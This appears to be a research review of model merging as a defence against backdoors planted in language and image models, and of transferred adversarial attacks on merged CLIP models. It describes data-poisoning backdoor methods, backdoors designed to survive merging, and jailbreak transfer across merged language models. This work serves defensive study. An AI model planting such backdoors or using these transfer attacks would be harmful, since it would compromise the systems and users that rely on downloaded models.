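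Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested merging as a backdoor defense, mainly on text classifiers. Averaging the weights of six BERT models cut the attack success rate across four datasets from 95% to 26%, compared with 20% for a model with no backdoor, and clean accuracy barely fell. The defender needs neither training data nor knowledge of the trigger. However, none of the attacks tested was designed to survive merging.

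### How averaging weakens a trigger

Suppose $n$ models have learned the same task from the same base $\theta_0$, and the first also has a backdoor. Its task vector is $c_1 + b$, where $c_1$ is what it learned about the task and $b$ is the change that makes it respond to the trigger. The other task vectors are $c_2, \dots, c_n$. The average of all the models is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i + \frac{b}{n}.$$

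The average of the $c_i$ should be about as useful as any one of them, because they all serve the same task. But averaging shrinks $b$ to $1/n$ of its original size.

For example, suppose a linear classifier calls a film review positive when its score is above zero, and the trigger lowers the backdoored model's score by 5. All the models agree on reviews without the trigger. They give one clearly positive review a score of 2 and one mildly positive review 0.5. With the trigger added, the averaged model gives these scores:

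| Models averaged | Effect of trigger | Clearly positive review | Mildly positive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | −1.67 | 0.33 | −1.17 |
| 6 | −0.83 | 1.17 | −0.33 |
| 11 | −0.45 | 1.55 | 0.05 |

Protecting the first review takes three models, but protecting the second takes eleven. Attack success should therefore fall gradually as the defender adds models. Defending against a trigger twice as strong would take about twice as many models.

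The other models don't have to be clean. If each has a different backdoor, each trigger still acts through only one model and the table stays the same. But if two of six models share a backdoor, its effect is −1.67, as if the defender had merged only three. Dilution also gives no reason to expect protection from ordinary adversarial inputs, which need no planted behaviour.

Real networks aren't linear, but a two-layer network without the non-linear step shows what depth adds. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, split the backdoor in such a network into parts. If the backdoor changes the layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, averaging with $n-1$ unchanged copies leaves

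$$\frac{1}{n}\left(W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1\right) + \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1.$$

The part that depends on both changes shrinks faster, by a factor of $n^2$. In their simulations this part was already small, so dividing by $n$ is still a fair approximation.

In an earlier defence, *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced a random share of a backdoored BERT's weights with the original clean, pre-trained ones and reset the embeddings of 200 suspicious words. They then fine-tuned the result on 64 clean examples, which Arora and colleagues' method doesn't need. Across seven versions of the attack on SST-2, the attack's average success rate fell from 100% to 16.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning without mixing left the success rate at 100%. BERT reached only 76.1% accuracy when they trained it on the 64 examples alone, so the mixed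 model must have kept much of what the backdoored one had learned.

### Results on BERT

Arora and colleagues planted backdoors by altering 20% of the training texts and giving them the label the attacker wanted. They used five attacks:

- BadNet inserts rare words.
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rewrites the text in an unusual grammatical form.
- LWS replaces words with synonyms.
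- BITE works in words that the model has come to associate with the attacker's label.

For each dataset, Arora and colleagues averaged the five backdoored models and one clean model in equal shares. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the five attacks, followed by clean accuracy. Z-Defense removes suspicious examples from the training data, and DAN uses internal activations to look for triggered inputs.

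| Dataset | Undefended | Merged | Clean model | Z-Defense | DAN | Clean accuracy, before / after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 39.6 | 29.4 | 92.4 / 92.9 |
| OLID, offensive tweets | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 57.1 | 27.2 | 83.5 / 84.5 |
| AG News, news topics | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 40.8 | 19.2 | 94.4 / 94.5 |
| QNLI, questions and answers | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 35.5 | 3.2 | 89.5 / 88.9 |

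The attack success rate on the clean model isn't zero because that model makes mistakes too, and some triggers change the text enough to cause more of them. BITE, for example, succeeds against the clean model 41% of the time on SST-2. The fair measure of the remaining backdoor effect is therefore the gap between the merged and clean models' rates, which is 1 to 11 percentage points.

DAN did much better than merging on two of the four datasets and let through fewer attacks on average (20%), although the paper's abstract describes merging as consistently better than recent defences. Arora and colleagues object that DAN has to know in advance exactly how many inputs contain a trigger, which a real defender wouldn't. Two other defences did worse than merging on every dataset. One of them, ONION, which deletes out-of-place words from the input, let through 58 to 89% of attacks.

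### How many models it takes

These are the attack success rates on SST-2 for different merges:

| Models merged | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| Backdoored and clean | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| Five with different backdoors | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
| The same five and a clean one | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
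| Clean model alone | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

Merging five backdoored models produced a much safer model than merging one backdoored model with one clean one. This is expected, since each backdoor keeps a fifth of its original weight in the first merge and half in the second.

The other models can be trained on different datasets if they do the same kind of task. Arora and colleagues merged each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on film, restaurant or product reviews. With one clean model, the attack success rate averaged between 56 and 87%, depending on the dataset. With two, it averaged between 31 and 49%, and with all three it was 26%. Clean accuracy fell by about a percentage point. They also merged the backdoored models with pairs of sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without knowing how the classifiers had been trained.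 This also lowered attack success considerably.

The strength of the backdoor also matters. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine passes over the data and the clean one for only three, the backdoor still succeeded 67.3% of the time after the two were merged. Longer training probably makes $b$ larger. Merging six models largely removed the problem, even when their training lengths varied at random.

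Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Arora's, write that averaging typically needs three to six models. They tested ten pairs of RoBERTa-large models on SST-2, and in most pairs both models had a backdoor. The mean attack success rate was 35% after averaging and 52% after TIES. TIES probably did worse because it trims small changes to the weights before merging, so where only the backdoored model changed a weight substantially, that change enters the merge undiluted. In Arora and colleagues' six-model merges, where more of the changes overlap, TIES and plain averaging did equally well.

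Li and colleagues' own method takes each weight matrix whole from one model or the other, with neighbouring matrices coming from different models where possible. This should break a backdoor that relies on several matrices working together. The method lowered the mean success rate to 28%, with most of the improvement on pairs that included BadNet. Li and colleagues also report that averaging works less well when several models share a backdoor, and that their method holds up better.

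### Larger models and generated text

Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model test on larger classifiers, using LoRA for the two 7-billion-parameter models. Averaged over the five attacks, the success rates before and after merging were:

| Dataset | RoBERTa-large | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8 / 19.1 | 94.6 / 17.0 | 95.2 / 17.0 |
| QNLI | 98.9 / 14.3 | 98.3 / 19.0 | 98.8 / 13.4 |

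Merging therefore worked at least as well as on BERT, though the paper gives no clean accuracy for these models.

They also tested three backdoors in instruction-following models, merging each backdoored model with a single clean one. One made the model produce a text chosen by the attacker, and merging reduced its success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%. Another pushed the model towards positive judgements, and its success rate fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model. The third made the model mention a particular brand, which it did in 3.4% of answers before merging and 0.2% afterwards.

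Halving the backdoor was enough here, unlike in most of the BERT tests. But the merged model did worse than the clean one on ordinary tasks. In the test of the attacker's text, for instance, the clean model answered 57.0% of easy science questions correctly, the merged model 53.0% and the backdoored model 45.3%. A defender who knew which model was clean would have done better to use it alone.

### When the merged models do different jobs

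People often merge models to combine different skills. The argument for dilution is weaker in that case because each skill, like the backdoor, exists in only one parent. A merging method that preserves the skills may preserve the backdoor too.

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two backdoored image classifiers with four clean ones, each trained for a different task. The merging method with the highest clean accuracy still left the attack success rate above 70% on the two backdoored tasks. Attack success also rose on tasks whose own models had been clean. Their defence searches for weights that seem to carry a backdoor and resets them to their pre-trained values. It lowered attack success by only 2 to 10 points and reduced accuracy by about one point.

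Backdoors don't always persist in such merges. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three Llama 3 8B models for different tasks, and the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in one of them fell from 100% to zero.

### Training a task vector against the backdoor

A defender whose merged model already has a backdoor can also try to counteract it. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, do this with a method called Linear Feature Path Minimization, or LFPM. Write $\theta_m = \theta_0 + \Delta_m$ for the backdoored merge. LFPM trains one more task vector, $\Delta_a$, and mixes it in:

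$$\theta' = \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\Delta_m + \alpha\Delta_a.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this already halves the backdoor, and $\Delta_a$ has to counteract the rest.

Ideally, the defender would train $\Delta_a$ on triggered images with the right labels, but the trigger is unknown. LFPM makes substitutes from 10,000 ordinary photographs:

1. Take the features, the list of numbers from which the model's final layer chooses a label. Learn to separate the directions that determine the right label from those that don't.
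2. Learn a prompt $P$, a few extra inputs that the model processes along with the image. The prompt should strongly change the second group of directions in the backdoored merge, but leave the first group alone in the clean pre-trained model. The assumption is that a trigger has a similar effect.
3. Train $\Delta_a$ so that the mixed model gives the right label $y$ in spite of the prompt.

The objective in the last step is

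$$\min_{\Delta_a}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta P\rVert\le r}\;\ell\Big(h\big((1-\alpha)\,g(x_{P+\Delta P};\theta_m) + \alpha\, g(x_{P+\Delta P};\theta_0+\Delta_a)\big),\,y\Big),$$

plus the ordinary loss on unaltered images. Here $g$ computes the features, $h$ is the final layer, and $x_{P+\Delta P}$ is the image with a slightly altered prompt. This is adversarial training with a much smaller search, since the inner step changes only the prompt.

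The objective mixes the two models' features, but the defender will mix their weights. When two models are fine-tuned from a common base, averaging their weights often roughly averages their features. Zhu and colleagues found that, after training, this held only for $\alpha$ between about 0.6 and 1. Their main test used $\alpha = 0.5$, outside that range, so the theory doesn't fully explain the result.

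They tested LFPM on merges of six versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different image task. The attacks came from earlier research on backdoors in merged models. One baseline subtracts the task vector of a backdoor made with a different trigger. Another, PAM, trains on the same substitute images as LFPM but searches for weights around which the loss stays low. The last column gives the share of the other tasks' predictions that the trigger changed.

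| Attack | Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Other predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 63.6 | 98.4 | 69.6 |
| | Subtraction | 42.9 | 64.2 | 58.5 |
| | PAM | 46.7 | 4.4 | 22.0 |
| | LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| LoRA | None | 58.4 | 86.1 | 59.0 |
| | Subtraction | 38.8 | 8.6 | 52.7 |
| | PAM | 52.2 | 3.1 | 24.3 |
| | LFPM | 54.5 | 3.8 | 26.7 |
| Designed against LFPM | None | 62.7 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
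| | Subtraction | 44.0 | 80.1 | 60.5 |
| | PAM | 49.1 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| | LFPM | 57.1 | 2.4 | 8.3 |

(The paper gives 9.9 instead of 11.7 for LFPM in the first test, but that average seems to include the attacked task.)

LFPM cut attack success to below 4%, even when the attacker had planned for it. With full fine-tuning, it beat PAM on all three measures. With LoRA, it kept about 2 points more clean accuracy, but PAM was slightly better on the other two measures. Clean accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, but the loss varied widely between tasks. In the first test, accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.2% to 45.7%, while accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects, didn't change.

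In the first test, the trigger also fooled a separate car classifier that apparently had no backdoor 79% of the time. The trigger must therefore work partly as an ordinary adversarial pattern, so some of LFPM's success may come from general robustness to such patterns.

Zhu and colleagues tested only image models. A version for language models would need substitutes for triggered text, and the trigger can be a rare word, a synonym or a grammatical form. It isn't obvious that one learned prompt could stand in for all of these.

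### Trusting downloaded models

Yuan and colleagues also built language-model backdoors that survive merging with clean models. Merging therefore doesn't guarantee that a downloaded model is safe, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily measure what remains of a backdoor.

Merging is most useful to someone who has several models for the same task and can't tell which are safe. The models should come from unrelated sources, because models from one developer, or models trained on the same tampered dataset, may share a backdoor. Someone who already has a trustworthy model for the task has little reason to merge it with an unknown one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the trigger fooled a clean RoBERTa model 4% of the time, but averaging that model with a BadNet model raised the rate to 39%.

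## Testing merged models with transferred attacks: Gangwal and Sharma, 2025

Merging can dilute a backdoor planted in one model, but ordinary adversarial inputs exploit weaknesses that all the models being merged may share. An attacker could therefore prepare inputs on one related model and use them against a merged model whose weights they have never seen. Gangwal and Sharma (2025), in *Merge Now, Regret Later*, tested this on image classifiers and concluded that merging can't be relied on as a defence, which their results support. They also claim that merging increases the risk, but their results support this for attacks prepared on the base model, not for those prepared on one of the models that were merged.

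Gangwal and Sharma tested no language models. Text models are merged with the same formulas and also share a base model, so the general finding may carry over to them. The numbers probably don't, because an attacker can't alter text as finely as an image. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) found that attacks transferred only moderately between text classifiers. However, in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) produced texts that could fool almost all existing models.

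### The attacker and the experiment

In Gangwal and Sharma's scenario, a company downloads several fine-tuned classifiers, merges them and uses the result to screen uploaded images. The attacker knows that the company merged models and which architecture it used. The attacker also has one related model, either the public base model or one of the fine-tuned classifiers. If it is one of the classifiers, the attacker may have uploaded it.

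Gangwal and Sharma fine-tuned CLIP for seven tasks: recognising car models, handwritten digits, satellite images, traffic signs, house numbers, aerial scenes and textures. They merged the models by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging, which learns a separate scaling factor for each task or layer. They used each method with and without Representation Surgery, which adds a small adapter for each task. The adapter moves the merged model's features towards those of the model fine-tuned for that task.

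Six attacks, these eight methods and seven datasets give 336 combinations. Five of the attacks use the gradients of the model the attacker holds, and Gangwal and Sharma ran each of these once on the base model and once on the fine-tuned parent. The sixth, Square Attack, tries random changes and observes the merged model's responses, so it isn't a transfer attack.

The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, or by up to 0.3 of its range for the digit images. This was much harsher than Dong and colleagues' main test of merged CLIP models, which allowed changes of only 2/255.

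### The relative success rate

An attack succeeds on an image if the model's prediction for the altered image differs from its prediction for the original. If $A_s$ is the success rate on the model $s$ that the attack was made on, and $A_m$ the rate on merged model $m$, the relative success rate is

$$R = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}\frac{A_m}{A_s}.$$

If an attack on 100 images changes 80 of the base model's predictions and an average of 60 of the merged models' predictions, the relative success rate is 75%. If it changes only 30 of the base model's predictions and the same 60 of the merged models', the rate is 200%, although the merged models are no easier to attack than in the first case.

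The strongest attack, NI-FGSM, had an average relative success rate of 98.51%. The rate was between 95 and 100% on every dataset when the attack was made on a fine-tuned parent, but ranged from 56% for digits to 194% for textures when it was made on the base model. Without the 194% result, the average falls to 91%.

The other attacks transferred less well, with average rates ranging from 57% for TI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient, to 90% for PGD, which starts from a random change and takes several steps. The average over all five gradient attacks is 84%. This fits IIIT Hyderabad's July 2026 summary of Sharma's thesis, which gives transfer rates "exceeding 80% on average", while the 2025 paper gives over 95%.

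Gangwal and Sharma interpret a relative rate of 80% to mean that 80% of the inputs that fool the original model also fool the merged one. The ratio doesn't show this, because the two models may fail on different images. Such a share also couldn't exceed 100%, but the relative rate reaches 194%.

### Why the ratio can mislead

On textures, the attack changed 33% of the base model's predictions and 63% of the merged models' predictions. Gangwal and Sharma suggest that the base model's low accuracy and noisy gradients made it hard to attack. Low accuracy is a plausible cause because the attacks push a model away from the right label, and nothing in them forces it to change an answer that is already wrong. The base model got 56% of the textures wrong before any attack.

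A test with a different architecture shows the problem more clearly. Gangwal and Sharma made NI-FGSM attacks on fine-tuned ResNet-50 models and used them against the same merged models as before. These are averages over the seven datasets:

| Attack made on | Own predictions changed | Merged models' predictions changed | Relative success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned parent, same architecture | 97.6 | 94.8 | 97 |
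| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 114 |

The attack did much less damage to the merged models, but the relative rate rose because the attack worked poorly on the ResNet models themselves. Gangwal and Sharma conclude that attacks from another architecture could be even more effective than direct ones, but the fall from 95% to 59% matters more to someone running a merged model.

Counting changed predictions also exaggerates the harm to weak models. On cars, the plain average of the models was right 63% of the time, and NI-FGSM attacks made on the base changed 92% of its predictions. So for at least 29% of the images, the attack changed a prediction that was already wrong. Such a change counts as a success even if the new label is the right one. Models with low accuracy often have thin margins, so even random noise of the same size might change many of their predictions. Reporting accuracy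 under attack, or adding a control with random noise, would have separated these effects.

### How an unmerged model compares

The relative success rate compares a merged model with the model the attacker holds. An owner deciding whether to merge would need to compare the merged model with an unmerged one for the same task. Gangwal and Sharma include this comparison in their tables for attacks made on the base model, but don't discuss it. The table gives the percentage of predictions changed, averaged over the seven datasets.

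| Attack made on the base | Base model | Fine-tuned model, unmerged | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.7 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| I-FGSM | 73.9 | 26.1 | 51.0 |
| PGD | 75.8 | 29.2 | 57.5 |
| NI-FGSM | 74.6 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| TI-FGSM | 61.5 | 6.6 | 18.3 |

Under all five attacks, the merged models changed more of their predictions than the unmerged fine-tuned models, but fewer than the base model. This is stronger evidence that merging increases risk than the 98.51% figure. Some of the difference must come from the merged models' lower accuracy, since they were right between 66 and 86% of the time and the fine-tuned models were right 93% of the time.

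Accuracy can't explain all of the difference in vulnerability between merged and fine-tuned models. On handwritten digits, the AdaMerging model was almost as accurate as the fine-tuned one, at 99.4% against 99.7%. But PGD attacks made on the base model changed 18.3% of the merged model's predictions and only 1.5% of the fine-tuned model's. NI-FGSM attacks changed 36.5% and 21.4%, respectively. Only FGSM, the simplest attack, changed fewer of the merged model's predictions than of the fine-tuned model's.

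A linear example shows how merging can bring back a weakness that fine-tuning had removed. Suppose a base classifier has weights $(2, 1)$, and fine-tuning for one task changes them to $(2, -2)$. Fine-tuning two other copies for different tasks leaves both weights unchanged, so averaging the three fine-tuned models gives $(2, 0)$. An attacker who may move each feature by 1 lowers the score most by moving each feature in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. The table shows how much each attack changes each model's score.

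| Model | Weights | Attack made on the base | Attack made on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 1) | −3 | −1 |
| Fine-tuned | (2, −2) | 0 | −4 |
| Average of three | (2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The attack made on the base model has no effect on the fine-tuned model, but it lowers the merged model's score by 2 because averaging undoes two thirds of the change from fine-tuning. However, averaging halves the damage from an attack made on the fine-tuned model.

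Merging gave little protection in the experiments. NI-FGSM attacks made on a fine-tuned parent changed 97.6% of that parent's predictions and 94.8% of the merged models'. The experiments did not test a second model fine-tuned separately from the same base for the same task, which an owner could use instead of merging. That model might also be vulnerable to transferred attacks. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studied unmerged image models built on public pre-trained ones and also considered attackers who have only the shared base.

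The missing comparison makes merging look better than it is against targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks made on the base model had a relative success rate of only 0.14%, and Gangwal and Sharma credit merging with a successful defence. But the same attacks changed at most 0.11% of the unmerged models' predictions to the attacker's label, so they almost always failed even without merging. Targeted attacks made on a fine-tuned parent had a relative success rate of 80.55%.

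Square Attack changed 85% of the merged models' predictions on average, compared with 82% for the unmerged fine-tuned models. This 3-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the merged models' scores on textures are all multiples of one ninth and so may be based on very few images.

### Stronger merging methods and plain averaging

Gangwal and Sharma also tested whether some merging methods are riskier than others. For each pair of methods, they calculated the difference in attack success rate for every combination of dataset, attack and attacker model. Seven datasets, five attacks and two attacker models gave 70 differences per pair. They used a paired t-test when the differences were roughly normally distributed and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test otherwise, and corrected the results for the number of tests.

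These are the averages without Representation Surgery:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Changed, attacks made on the base | Changed, attacks made on a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.2 | 61.2 | 83.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.1 | 42.1 | 78.5 |
| TIES | 74.3 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| AdaMerging | 79.1 | 49.5 | 84.1 |

Gangwal and Sharma first find that transfer attacks are more successful against models merged with stronger methods, meaning those with higher clean accuracy. AdaMerging was clearly easier to attack than task arithmetic, with an effect size of 0.77, where 0.5 counts as large. The difference between AdaMerging and TIES was small, with an effect size of 0.25, and is less than half a point when both kinds of attack are weighted equally.

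The small difference from TIES was statistically significant only when Gangwal and Sharma pooled the attacks. None of the five attacks showed a significant difference alone, with or without Representation Surgery. The 70 differences come from the same few merged models and from similar attacks on the same images, so they aren't independent, and the p-values probably overstate how certain the result is.

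Plain averaging doesn't fit this finding, since it had the lowest clean accuracy and the highest overall attack success. Gangwal and Sharma treat this as a separate result and say they noticed it only after seeing the data. The difference in attack success between plain averaging and the other three methods was statistically significant, but the table shows that it comes from attacks made on the base. Against attacks made on a fine-tuned parent, AdaMerging was slightly easier to fool than plain averaging.

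For NI-FGSM, Representation Surgery lowered average success from 68.4% to 64.6% when the attack was made on the base, but raised it from 94.0% to 95.6% when the attack was made on a parent. The increase was not significant for TI-FGSM, and success decreased for FGSM. Gangwal and Sharma then pooled only the three attacks with significant increases and tested them again. Selecting the attacks this way was bound to give a stronger result, so the second test adds little support. Representation Surgery also raised clean accuracy by about 10 points, which many owners would accept in return for an increase of 1.5 points in attacks that already succeeded 94% of the time.

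### Gangwal and Sharma's explanations

Gangwal and Sharma attribute the effect of Representation Surgery to the similarity between models. The adapters make the merged model behave more like the fine-tuned parent and less like the base, so attacks made on the parent transfer better and those made on the base transfer worse. This matches the pattern in the linear example and fits the results well.

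To explain the AdaMerging results, Gangwal and Sharma cite earlier findings that attacks transfer better to more accurate models and to models with similar decision boundaries. Accuracy alone can't explain the results, given how plain averaging performed.

To explain why attacks transfer to models merged by plain averaging, Gangwal and Sharma start from research suggesting that averaging models' weights roughly averages their outputs. If so, they argue, the merged model's gradient should point towards the centre of its parents' gradients. They prove that this direction has the highest possible average cosine similarity to the parents' gradients, which would make an attack on any one parent transfer well.

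They then measured the cosine between each merged model's gradient and this centre. The mean was 0.028 for plain averaging and 0.009 for the other methods. The difference is statistically significant, but if the explanation were right, the cosine for plain averaging should be close to 1. A cosine of 0.028 means an angle of more than 88 degrees, so the gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction they predicted.

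A simpler explanation is that plain averaging stays closer to the base, because with seven models it keeps only a seventh of each task vector. The merged model would then share more of the base's weaknesses, which would explain why plain averaging did worst against attacks made on the base but not against those made on a parent.

### Proposed remedies

On the car dataset, Gangwal and Sharma tried four ways of altering an image before classification. Reducing the number of colour levels, compressing the image as a JPEG and adding slight noise made no significant difference. Averaging predictions over 30 crops of the image reduced attack success modestly, but it also lowered clean accuracy a lot and required 30 runs of the model per image.

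Gangwal and Sharma propose a merging method that would give the tasks different weights and penalize vulnerability to transfer attacks. They haven't tested it, and they suspect that accurate merging and resistance to transfer attacks may conflict.

Gangwal and Sharma rule out adversarial training because whoever merges the models usually lacks the training data. But a model can be adversarially trained before the merge, like the image models that Croce et al. and Dong et al. merged. Gangwal and Sharma merged models without such training, so their results apply to merging alone.

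An owner could also keep the parent models private. Averaged over the merged models, NI-FGSM changed 95% of predictions when the attacker had a parent model and 67% when they had only the base model. An attacker might overcome this protection by fine-tuning their own copy of the base model for the same task, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Does merging give robustness for free?

A month before this paper, Gangwal and Sharma had presented a smaller conference study, *Investigating Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Model Merging* (2025), with nearly the opposite message. It covered two merging methods and three datasets. In 46 of 48 cases, attacks were no more successful on the merged model than on the model they were made on. In 15 of 24 cases, a stronger merging method did not increase their success. On their poster, Gangwal and Sharma suggested that merging could give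 a "free lunch" of robustness, and they left the theory and statistical tests for later.

The later paper has far more data, but much of the change comes from how the results are interpreted. The earlier study treated any drop in success between the attacker's model and the merged model as evidence for merging, while the later one treated success close to that on the attacker's model as evidence against it. By the earlier standard, the later results would still look fairly good, since NI-FGSM was less successful on the merged model in 89 of 112 cases. But attacks normally lose some success when they move to a different model, so this is little evidence about the effect of merging. The unmerged fine-tuned models are a better comparison, and attacks from the base model were more successful on the merged models than on those.

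The finding about stronger methods may also depend on which methods are compared. In the later data, average attack success was lower with each of the other three methods than with plain averaging, but it was higher with AdaMerging than with task arithmetic.

The phrase "free lunch" comes from Arora and colleagues, who used it to describe removing backdoors. Gangwal and Sharma present their results as challenging a prevailing belief that merging gives free robustness. The two sets of results don't conflict, because a backdoor is usually in only one parent model, while a weakness inherited from the shared base is in more than one.

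Some evidence suggests that language models inherit weaknesses too. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that jailbreaks transfer better to a fine-tuned model when they were made on its own pre-trained base than when they were made on an unrelated model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that some jailbreaks work across many models merged from the same base, but much less well on models merged from a different base.
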